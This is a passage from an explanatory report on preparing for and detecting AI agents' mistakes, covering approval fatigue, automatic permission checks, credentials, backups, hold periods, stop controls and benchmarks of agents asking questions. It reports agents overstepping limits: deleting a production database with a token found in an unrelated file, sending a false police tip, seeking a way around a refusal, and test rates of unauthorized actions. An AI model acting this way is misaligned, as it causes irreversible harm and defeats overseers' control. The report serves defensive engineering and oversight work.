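Sasha Slankamenac, an AI specialist at the technology company Dariel, applies a similar rule to AI tools that respond to security incidents. He told IT-Online that such a tool should be allowed to take easily undone actions with little or no approval, but should have less authority as actions become harder to reverse or have wider effects. He would enforce the most serious limits through permissions rather than the prompt. An agent will probably obey a written rule against disabling a privileged account, he says, but if the rule matters, the agent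 should not have that permission without a built-in approval step. At PocketOS, a token that could only manage web addresses would have made the deletion fail, whatever the agent guessed about the volume.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents, and Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* gives the study's figure for irreversible actions as 0.8%. At that rate, checking every irreversible action would mean about eight checks a day for an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day. The figure includes a lot of programming work, which is easy to undo, so an agent that manages live servers or sends payments would probably need many more checks.

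### What approvals cost

The usual check before an agent acts is a prompt where a person approves or denies the next step. The time spent directly on these approvals each day is the number of approvals multiplied by the time each one takes, and two experiments provide times per approval.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without a software background approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took 142.1 seconds on average for all 18, or about 7.9 seconds per action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt and 38.6 seconds when volunteers saw the original instructions and a full log of earlier steps.

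| Approvals a day | At 7.9 seconds each | At 16.3 seconds each | At 38.6 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Under 1 minute | 1.4 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 50 | 6.6 minutes | 14 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 500 | 1 hour 6 minutes | 2 hours 16 minutes | 5 hours 22 minutes |

Five careful approvals a day take a person almost no time, but 500 take most of a working day. These figures exclude the interruption to the person's other work and the time the agent waits for an answer, which can be a whole night.

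The extra seconds do lead to fewer unsafe approvals. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests with the plain prompt and 32.5% with the full log. With a redesigned screen that stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, the rate was 24.2% and the median time fell to 33.2 seconds. The difference in unsafe approvals between the log and the redesigned screen could be due to chance.

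### Approving without reading

In daily use, people seem to pay far less attention than in these experiments. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

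Anthropic used this result to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than a company's engineers would be. But the dangerous request was rare in this study, which makes it more realistic than the other experiments in that respect. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect a dangerous one. By contrast, half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's. With ordinary prompts, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests in Hossain's experiment and 60% in Yan's.

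Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve actions faster.

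Some people switch off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

If reviewers tire, asking them to approve more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions and a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes less reliable with each one. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse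 as they saw more prompts, but they missed most dangerous commands from the start, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

Yan's experiment is another reason not to expect too much from fewer prompts, because people who had fewer decisions to make were no stricter in making them. One group set standing rules in advance and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. The comparison is uneven, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it.

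### Fewer prompts and automatic checks

One way to save reviewers' attention is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area from which it cannot reach other systems, and require approval only when it tries to leave. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cuts prompts by 84%. That would reduce 500 approvals a day to 80, and the time spent on them at the careful pace from more than five hours to about 50 minutes. This works only if the sandbox is actually closed, an assumption that failed in Anthropic's own hacking tests.

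People can also approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they appear to give plans more thought. But a plan can leave out an important detail, such as which volume the agent will delete.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another option, in which a second model does the checking. Actions that cannot change anything and edits inside the project folder skip the check. For the rest, a fast filter that leans towards blocking gives a yes or no, and a slower step with written reasoning reconsiders whatever it flags. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and turns to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

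In Anthropic's tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check did better in the later study with the 1,053 testers, stopping 89% of the dangerous commands, but those were clearly dangerous. The 52 real cases are closer to a context failure, although they are few. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

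The check is better suited to ambiguous instructions than to outdated information. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and treats whatever the user did not clearly authorise as forbidden, so "clean up old branches" would not be enough to permit a mass deletion. But if the user plainly asked the agent to delete unused volumes and the inventory is three weeks old, the checking model, like the agent, has no information that payroll now uses one of them. Anthropic has since given the check some current facts, such as whether a code folder contains unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

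A human reviewer can also lack context, as Grigorev did when he let the destroy command run without knowing about the swapped state file. Reading more carefully would have helped only if it had led him to look at that file.

### What a hold period adds

A hold period can work even when nobody had the missing fact at the time of the action, because people often discover the mistake afterwards, when they find that something they need has disappeared. It works only if they can detect the mistake, decide what to do and cancel the action before the hold ends. Crane and Grigorev both noticed their losses within about an hour, so a 48-hour hold on deletion would have given them plenty of time to cancel it.

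The hold has to cover every route to the action. Railway's recovery window did not yet cover the API, which the PocketOS agent used. The agent must also be unable to end the hold early, for example by emptying the trash.

Holding an action before it becomes final works better for deletions than for other actions, because keeping a deleted volume in storage costs little. A payment or message held for an hour is an hour late even when it is correct, so a business will usually accept only a short delay. A short delay helps only if someone notices the mistake quickly, and senders may have no reason to look. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which is longer than any practical hold on a web form would last.

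## What to prepare before an incident

Narrowing an agent's permissions or adding a hold period can't stop a deletion that has already gone through, so most of the protection against fast mistakes has to be in place before the agent starts work. Public agencies and industry groups have published guidance that a team can build on, although much of it is written for incidents involving an attacker.

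### The published guidance

NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices in October 2026, which the NSA lists under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want operators to design controls that assume agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The practices mainly address agents that depart from their instructions without an attacker's involvement.

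The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is an industry document edited by staff at companies such as IBM, Cisco and Microsoft. Its stated aim is to limit the effects of "AI system exploitation", and all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks. An agent's own mistake appears in one row of a table of incident types, labelled "Rogue Agentic AI", with the example of an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks.

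The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) presents the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), which is a concept rather than software. The institute leaves detailed procedures to later publications. It defines an AI incident as behaviour that unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what an organisation or society will tolerate. An honest mistake can meet that definition, but in the institute's only scenario about an agent, a prompt injection causes a planning agent to ship goods from a warehouse at night.

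In-Q-Tel wrote a guidebook in 2024 for teams that know ordinary incident response but have little experience of AI failures. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation about it, reports that 95% of 169 publicly known AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, and the ones without an attacker include discrimination and opaque decisions, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent will delete the wrong files. It does explain why In-Q-Tel treats failures without an attacker as a separate category.

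Companies that use agents also have a guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1 and wrote with the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* describes the guide as covering risks from agents' own behaviour as well as outside threats. Its central advice, as quoted in the newsletter TinyFish, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

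| Text | Written for | Treatment of a mistake without an attacker | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US practices | Organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents | Main subject | Access limits, shutdown, restart |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security teams, engineers, managers and policymakers | One row in a table; all sample playbooks are attacks | Inventory, roles, logging |
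| Japan AI Safety Institute | Organisations that run AI, including small ones | Within the definition; the agent scenario is an attack | Design of stop controls |
| In-Q-Tel guidebook | Practitioners new to AI failures | A category alongside attacks | Containment plan, list of policy questions |
| Joint guidance of May 2026 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents | Included among the risks | Priorities before deployment |

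### Does the US guidance fit companies that only use agents?

The main objection to the ten practices is that they suit laboratories better than the companies where most agents work. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote the TechRadar article points out that the practices call for monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. They leave out the identity layer, which consists of the accounts, access tokens and permission grants through which a deployed agent acts.

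The omission matters most when a vendor runs the agent. If a company rents a purchasing agent, the vendor holds the trajectory and controls the machine and its network connection, so a company that monitored only the four layers on the list could end up monitoring almost nothing. The logs of its own login service and ordering system may be its only independent evidence of what the agent did.

The agencies state that the practices "may also apply to deployers", but this doesn't supply the missing identity layer. The practices do partly address identity by calling for minimal access rights and for revoking credentials after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they also refer to NIST IR 8587, a report on protecting identity tokens. A company can adopt the practices and add its login and permission logs to the monitoring list.

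The narrow audience also looks deliberate. NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the agency's May workshop and sets out its plans, proposes several documents. According to MeriTalk, SP 800-61 would have a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse and malfunction. Related guidance would deal with incidents involving autonomous agents. A separate voluntary document would cover highly capable agents during training and evaluation, which matches the scope of the ten practices. If NIST completes this plan, Part B would be a better place for guidance on an ordinary company's agent mistakes, but for now it is only a possibility.

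Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments to NIST, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both think the federal definition of an incident fits poorly when an authorised agent causes harm. That definition arguably does cover a breach of company policy, so a company can reduce the uncertainty by stating in its policy that an agent's damaging mistake counts as an incident.

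The May guidance partly answers the objection, because CISA and the NSA had already addressed deployers five months earlier. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) confirms that the May guidance is intended partly for organisations that deploy and operate agents. The National Law Review is therefore wrong to call the ten practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about agent risks. But the May guidance is about adopting agents safely, and a team still needs a procedure for responding to incidents.

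Companies outside the intended audience may still be judged against the ten practices. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the definition of a control incident to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

### An inventory of agents

When an agent starts deleting things, the responder needs to know who owns it, what it can access and how to cut it off. An inventory records this in advance. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends listing all models in production, with their owners, data, risks and importance to the business. A list of models is not detailed enough for agents, because two agents that run on the same model may have very different access. The TechRadar article instead proposes an entry for each agent with its owner, its access and the model it runs on.

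An entry for the hypothetical storage clean-up agent could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Storage clean-up, with model and harness versions |
| Owner | Two named people with phone numbers |
| Scope | Delete up to ten unused volumes a day in the test account |
| Tools | List volumes, read usage dates, delete a volume |
| Credentials issued | One key for the test account, valid for an hour |
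| Other credentials within reach | A deployment key in a shared folder (to be removed) |
| How to stop it | Disable the key in the access console |
| Backups | Nightly copies in a separate account |

The line on other credentials is easy to leave out. Jer Crane's agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token it found in a file unrelated to its task, so a list of credentials issued to the agent would not have shown the danger. To fill in that line, someone has to search every folder and settings file the agent can read.

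Writing the first entry may take an hour or two, but keeping the list current takes more effort in the long run. Owners change jobs, developers add tools, and contact numbers stop working. If the inventory is not updated, the responder relies on outdated information, just as the agent did. The Japan AI Safety Institute favours machine-readable records of a system's components and dependencies, which software can update after each change. It accepts that a parts list alone does not show how the system behaves while it runs.

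Unregistered agents are the other weakness. A company can refuse to issue them credentials, which gives developers a reason to register their agents. But that rule won't catch an employee who installs an agent at home and connects it to her work mailbox with her own password.

### A written task scope

The US agencies ask operators to define the security boundary and the permitted actions of each agent. A company can do this in half a page that names the systems, data, actions and quantities that belong to the task, and the point at which the agent should stop. Responders can then compare the agent's actions with these limits. They can also settle some arguments about whether an action was a control incident, because an explicit limit is easier to apply than an implicit one.

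A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the agent that submitted the false tip to the Philadelphia police had been limited to reading pages and clicking links, submitting the form would have been outside its scope. A permitted list also causes more interruptions, because the agent will need harmless actions that the scope's author did not foresee, and someone must add them each time. If each addition takes a week, staff will probably start writing scopes so broad that they exclude nothing.

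A scope that seems clear to its author can also be ambiguous to other people. One easy test is to show a colleague the scope and a list of ten possible actions, then ask which ones it permits. A colleague of the manager who wrote "clear out the old accounts" might well have asked what "old" meant.

For an agent that buys or sells, the scope may have legal effects. The Japan AI Safety Institute discusses a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which treats an automated system's action as the action of whoever uses the system, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The other party cannot rely on an action if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A company whose agent orders ten thousand chairs would probably be better placed if it had told the supplier that the agent never orders more than fifty. But a model law has no force until a country adopts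 it.

According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also advise operators to start or resume runs and deployments only if senior leadership accepts the level of risk. One risk assessment can cover several runs, but approval for an agent to read invoices shouldn't carry over if someone later allows it to pay them.

### Credentials

The TechRadar article recommends giving each agent its own credential, with narrow rights and a short lifetime. Narrow rights are the main protection against a fast mistake. A short lifetime would not have helped PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds and even a one-hour token would have been valid throughout. It is more useful against an agent that someone forgot to switch off or that keeps making small errors overnight.

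Giving each agent its own credentials makes it easier to stop one agent and to trace its actions in the logs. If five agents share one key, revoking it stops all five, and the person on duty may hesitate because the other four are doing useful work. The logs will also show that the shared account deleted a file, but not which agent did it.

Twelve agents that each use four systems need 48 credentials, so a company needs software to issue and renew them. A short-lived credential can also expire partway through a task. If this happens when an agent has moved 3,000 of 5,000 files, the files stay split between two folders until someone renews the credential and the agent resumes from where it stopped.

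A credential can also have wider rights than its owner believes, as Crane's token did. A team can check by creating a test storage volume and trying to delete it with the agent's credential. If the deletion works and the agent's task doesn't include deleting, the rights are too broad. The team should repeat the test after the provider changes its permission system. It should also try to create a new credential with the agent's existing one, because an agent that can do this can keep its access after the original expires.

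### Separate test and live systems

Mistakes do less damage when an agent works on a copy of the system, provided that the copy has no connection to the original. The two should have separate accounts, and the copy should contain no live passwords or keys. The US agencies also recommend single-use machines, which the team discards after a run, and a short list of permitted network addresses that the agent can reach only through a monitored gateway.

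A realistic copy costs money to run, and someone has to fill it with data that resembles real customers' data without exposing any of theirs. Combining systems is very tempting even when it saves very little money, as it did for Alexey Grigorev.

One shared element, such as the token at PocketOS or the internet connection in Anthropic's tests, is enough to defeat the separation. Before each run, a script on the test machine can try to open a public website and connect to the live database. Both attempts should fail. The check takes seconds and doesn't rely on anyone remembering how a colleague configured the network.

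The agencies also advise testing such controls with people and AI systems before relying on them. They recommend using AI systems for this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, since an agent that finds a gap in the controls may exploit it.

### Backups that the agent cannot delete

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data from copies held by their hosting companies, but neither could have counted on those copies. A company can arrange the same protection for itself by keeping backups in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials, and by setting them so that no ordinary account can delete them before a fixed date.

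With nightly backups, the company pays for extra storage and can still lose up to 24 hours of work done since the last copy. More frequent copies reduce the loss but cost more. Hourly copies are probably worth the cost for a restaurant's reservations, but not for an archive of old newsletters.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises teams to test restoration regularly. Its backup advice concerns models and embeddings (numerical representations of documents that a search system uses), so teams have to extend it to the business data that an agent can delete. A restoration test should also record how long the job takes, because even a complete backup leaves the company closed for two days if it takes that long to load.

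Damage that builds up unnoticed is harder to repair. If an agent enters wrong prices for 40 days before anyone notices, and the company keeps backups for 30 days, every remaining copy contains wrong prices. Keeping one copy a month for a year would preserve the correct prices at modest cost. Backups can't undo sending a message or disclosing a customer list to the wrong company.

### Hold periods on deletions

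A hold period before final deletion works better if the owner receives a daily list of the items waiting in it, even when the hold covers every route to deletion and the agent cannot end it early. The owner may then spot a mistake before anyone needs the missing item.

The direct cost of holding deleted data is storage. A company that deletes two terabytes a day and holds them for seven days needs room for 14 extra terabytes. The delay may also conflict with privacy law if a customer has asked the company to erase personal data by a certain date. An exemption for such requests is reasonable, but it should require a person's approval so that the agent can't use it for ordinary deletions.

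Hold periods can mislead an agent whose task is to free space if it doesn't know that deleted volumes still take up space during the hold. The agent may delete a volume, find the disk as full as before and delete another. The tool should therefore report that the system is holding the volume until a given date and has not yet freed any space.

### A stop control outside the agent's reach

The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for an isolated control interface that has higher privileges than the AI system and keeps working when the system misbehaves. This might be a switch in the company's access console that disables the agent's credentials. Summer Yue had no such control on her phone and could only send messages to the agent.

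A team needs a separate administrator account for the switch that stops the agent, and has to test the switch regularly. The switch can still fail if it depends on something the agent can break. For instance, an agent that manages network settings could cut the connection to the console responders use to control it. Responders need a second way in, such as a different network or the hosting company's emergency line.

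People may also be afraid to use a switch that stops too much. The institute sorts AI systems by whether operators can observe them and whether operators can control them. Operators who can control a system but can't see what is wrong tend to overreact, for example by shutting everything down. The institute therefore recommends controls that can disable one tool or one outside connection at a time. An operator at three in the morning will find it easier to remove the mail agent's right to delete, while leaving it able to read and sort, than to switch off the company's mail.

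Controls that stop only part of an agent's activity take more work to build, and responders may spend time working out exactly what to shut off while the damage continues. A company should build a full stop first, then add partial stops where a full stop would be too disruptive.

The team also has to decide what happens when a safeguard fails. The US agencies ask for shutdown policies that cover control failures and monitor outages, as well as unintended activity by the agent. Stopping every agent whenever a monitor fails would interrupt a lot of harmless work. A sensible compromise is to stop the agents that can delete data or make payments and let read-only agents continue.

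Brennen's presentation adds that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and that before deployment every system needs a short-term containment plan to cover that time. If an agent handles invoices, the plan should state who will handle them without it, from which list and with what access. The plan takes staff time to prepare and goes out of date if nobody practises it. But a manager who knows that two clerks can take over by noon is more likely to approve stopping the agent, or to forgive someone who has already stopped it.

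### Who may stop the agent without asking

Someone on duty needs the authority to use the switch immediately. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of responsibilities, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, and the legal and compliance team must be consulted. That is reasonable for a planned withdrawal, but an agent that deletes two messages a second would delete another 1,200 during a ten-minute call with the legal team.

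The playbook should name people who may stop an agent first and explain afterwards. It should also state that nobody will be blamed for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, as long as they had a reason at the time. Some unnecessary stops will be expensive, for instance if they interrupt a payroll run halfway. For that kind of task, the playbook can specify a safe stopping point, such as the end of the current batch if each batch is short.

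Constant cover is the larger expense. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small company can't afford that. It can instead restrict agents with destructive permissions to working hours, or rely on an automatic limit at night and accept that it will sometimes stop an agent unnecessarily.

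Brennen's list of nine topics for a response policy includes when to watch an incident and when to intervene. Watching a human intruder for a while can be useful because their movements may reveal other accounts they control. Responders learn much less from watching an agent that has made an honest mistake, since a properly configured harness has already recorded its trajectory, so the default for agents should be to intervene.

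A decision can stall because the person named to make it has left the company, lost access to the console after a password change, or assumed that a colleague has already acted. Naming one person per shift, with one deputy who takes over after two minutes without an answer, removes much of the doubt about who should act.

### A severity scale

A severity scale determines who has to know about an incident and how soon. The US agencies recommend severity scoring, and the Coalition for Secure AI suggests ranking incidents by how far the damage has spread, the regulatory consequences and the effect on customers. In the talk that TechTarget reports, Gartner's Craig Porter recommends setting escalation rules in advance according to regulatory and technical severity.

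For agents' mistakes, a simple scale can start from whether the company can undo the harm and whether it has reached anyone outside.

| Level | Criterion | Example | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | A control stopped the action | The storage system refused a deletion | Agent's owner, within a week |
| Low | Inside the company and fully reversible | Files in the wrong folders | Agent's owner, the same day |
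| Medium | Work interrupted, but a tested backup exists | A deleted booking database | Security lead, immediately |
| High | Permanent loss, or any effect on an outside party | A customer list sent to the wrong firm | Security lead, legal team and a senior manager, immediately |

On this scale, the false tip to the Philadelphia police is a high-level incident because it went to an outside party. Scoring by actual damage would have ranked it at the bottom, although the police objected to the delay in telling them. But under the stricter rule, a misdirected lunch invitation to a supplier also counts as high, so a company with many agents that contact outsiders will need an exception for trivial messages.

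Early severity scores are often wrong because responders can't yet see the whole effect. The playbook can require responders who are unsure between two levels to assume the higher one until they have evidence for the lower. It should also let them stop the agent without scoring the incident first, because waiting for a score would add to the delay that the scale was supposed to reduce.

### Turning prohibitions into permissions

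The most reliable protection against a lost instruction is to find each standing prohibition in the prompt and, where possible, build it into the system that the agent acts on. Compaction can remove a rule from the agent's context, but a mail service or storage system that checks permissions at every call will still block the prohibited action.

| Rule in the prompt | Enforced version |
|---|---|
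| Do not publish the price list | The agent's account has no right to publish |
| Take no action until I approve | Read-only access, with changes only through a tool that requires the user's approval |
| Never order more than 50 items | A limit in the ordering system |
| Do not delete anything important | None until someone defines "important" |

Yue's instruction was of the second type. If OpenClaw had had only read access to her mail, it could still have suggested what to delete after it lost the instruction, but the mail service would have blocked any deletions.

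The work falls mainly on the companies that deploy agents. The Coalition for Secure AI assigns control of prompts and context to application developers and the organisations that use the applications, while the model's provider is responsible for the model and its basic safeguards. Someone has to find the rules in the prompt and persuade the owners of several other systems to add limits. These limits also make the agent less flexible, because an owner can no longer make an exception just by telling the agent.

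Permissions fail if there is another route to the same result. An agent that can't publish through the shop's website may still be able to edit the file that the website displays. A refusal can also prompt an agent to look for such a route, as happened with the Medicare portal. The refusal message should tell the agent to stop and report to a person, but the permission must hold even if the agent ignores the message. The rule should also stay in the prompt, so that the agent is less likely to waste time on calls that will fail.

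### Reinserting instructions after compaction

Some instructions, such as "keep the tone formal" or "ask me if a customer seems upset", can't become permissions because they depend on judgement. The harness can store the operator's instructions separately from the conversation. After each compaction, it assembles the new input from the stored instructions, word for word, followed by the summary and the most recent messages. The shop owner's request not to publish the price list would then still be in the agent's input after 200 tool calls.

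The stored text takes up room in every input, but 500 words of instructions are a small part of a long run. Deciding what to store is harder. If the shop owner writes in her fortieth message that the agent should leave the Christmas items alone, a harness that stores only the opening instructions will lose that message at the next compaction. A model asked to pick out the important messages might also miss some. A simpler method is to keep everything the user wrote and summarise only the agent's messages and the tool results, which usually make up most of a long run.

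Keeping every instruction can also leave the agent with conflicting ones. If the owner prohibits publishing and later writes "you can publish now", the agent needs to know the order of the two messages to tell which applies. The harness should therefore store each instruction with its time. The model may still overlook this information, so reinserting instructions is a weaker safeguard than limiting the agent's access permissions, and it should not replace those limits when an action is irreversible.

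A team can test its harness by giving an agent a harmless rule, filling the conversation with long documents until compaction occurs, and then asking for something the rule forbids. If the agent obeys the rule once, that is weak evidence, because the model writes a different summary each time the conversation is compacted.

### Looking up the target before a destructive call

The harness can require an agent to look up the relevant facts again before any destructive call, because an agent whose instructions are intact can still act on outdated facts.

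In the payroll example, the agent requests the deletion of a volume that its three-week-old inventory lists as unused. The harness holds the call and queries the storage system for the volume's last write, the programs connected to it and the account it belongs to. It compares the results with conditions the team wrote in advance, for example no connected programs and no writes for 90 days. Payroll wrote to the volume this morning, so the harness refuses the call and returns the reason to the agent. The harness has to do the look-up itself because an agent may skip it if its context already contains an answer.

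The same method might have saved Grigorev's platform. He wanted to remove duplicates that Terraform had created that evening, and before running a destroy command, Terraform can list what it would remove. A rule against deleting anything more than a day old would have stopped the command.

Each look-up adds perhaps a few seconds, which hardly matters for an action as rare as a permanent deletion. Writing the conditions takes longer, because volumes, customer records and payments each need their own. Poorly chosen conditions also cause false refusals. If a backup program writes a small file to every volume each night, no volume will look unused, and the team will be tempted to switch the check off.

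A look-up can return a wrong answer if it relies on the same false information as the agent. With the four hundred trial payments, rereading the agent's notes would only have turned up the same claim that the server was a test server. The harness would have had to check with the payment provider whether the credentials were live.

The facts can also change in the short time between the look-up and the deletion. Some systems guard against this by letting the caller attach the version number from the look-up, so that the deletion fails if anything has changed since. But a look-up can find only what a system has recorded. If finance plans to move its archive to an empty volume next week and has told only one colleague, the volume will pass every check, and the company will have to rely on the hold period to get it back.

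## Detecting that an agent has misread its task or lacks a fact

A hold period helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and ordinary security alarms are unlikely to help with that. Many companies collect their logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which raises an alarm when log entries match a rule. According to the trade publication SC Media, the standard rules react to the amount and speed of activity and to known attack patterns, not to an agent that exceeds its task. The agent that deletes the payroll volume triggers none of these rules because it uses its own valid key and makes a single call that its account permits.

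SC Media advises companies to extend their existing alarm systems, because a separate one for agents would become "a second console nobody watches". This works only if the harness sends the existing system a record of each tool call and the task's limits.

An agent's mistake can be detected at several points. The agent may ask a question before it acts, a rule may flag the call it requests, or a second model may identify the problem while reading the run. If all of these fail, detection depends on the receiving system or an affected person.

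### When the agent asks

A question from the agent is the earliest possible warning because it comes before any harm. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context do not determine which actions the user wants. "Clear out the old accounts" is underspecified by itself, but not if an earlier message explains that old accounts are the ones customers have closed. An agent that cannot tell what the user wants should ask or hold off.

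Agents often carry on when they need to ask a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this partly to developers training models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when they need to ask one.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask questions when a task is missing details. They took tasks from three benchmarks and removed one or two details from each, such as which dataset to use, to produce 285 incomplete versions. The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original task and answered only questions about the missing details. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent asked at least one question.

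| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact figures matter less than how much they vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in most office tasks but hardly ever in code repair. Asking rarely is sometimes reasonable, because in 35 of the 100 code-repair versions agents could reliably work out the missing detail themselves. But in another 31 versions they always failed without it, and Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in those either.

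Asking the user helped but did not fully make up for the missing information. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every complete version in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions when it had no user to ask and 78% when it had one.

Vague wording can be worse than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident wrong assumptions, but when they left the detail out entirely, agents were more likely to ask a question. The manager's "old accounts" is vague in much the same way, although Pu and colleagues did not study requests with several valid meanings.

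The operator's prompt also affects how often an agent asks questions. Across 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The gain from asking also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points of task progress. An operator who writes "don't bother me with details" therefore weakens the earliest detector, the agent's questions. But agents can also ask too much. Of the GPT-5.2 runs with questions, 38% included unnecessary ones, and people who receive many needless questions will probably start answering them without thinking.

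A company can test its own agent for both faults. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave coding agents a random mix of complete and incomplete tasks, with prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. A good agent asks often about the incomplete tasks and almost never about the complete ones. The test needs both kinds because an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score on incomplete tasks alone.

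Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that, in everyday use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and the study doesn't count times it should have asked and didn't.

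In the same study, 32% of users' interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction. These interruptions depend on someone watching, so an agent that runs overnight doesn't get them. Even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of turns.

The harness can also make the agent ask before it continues. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 tests of harmless requests in which a careless agent would do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is the only copy of the live system's passwords. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let the agent proceed by default, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness.

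These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because the scenarios were designed to elicit the behavior being measured. The same is true of *SNARE* (2026), where agents took unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

Qu and colleagues also compared prompts that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without the paragraph and in none with it. This supports writing the task scope into the prompt. It also suggests that an agent could start overstepping if compaction drops that paragraph halfway through a run. If a team tests its agent with the scope spelled out but deploys it without that text, the tests won't measure how often the deployed agent oversteps.

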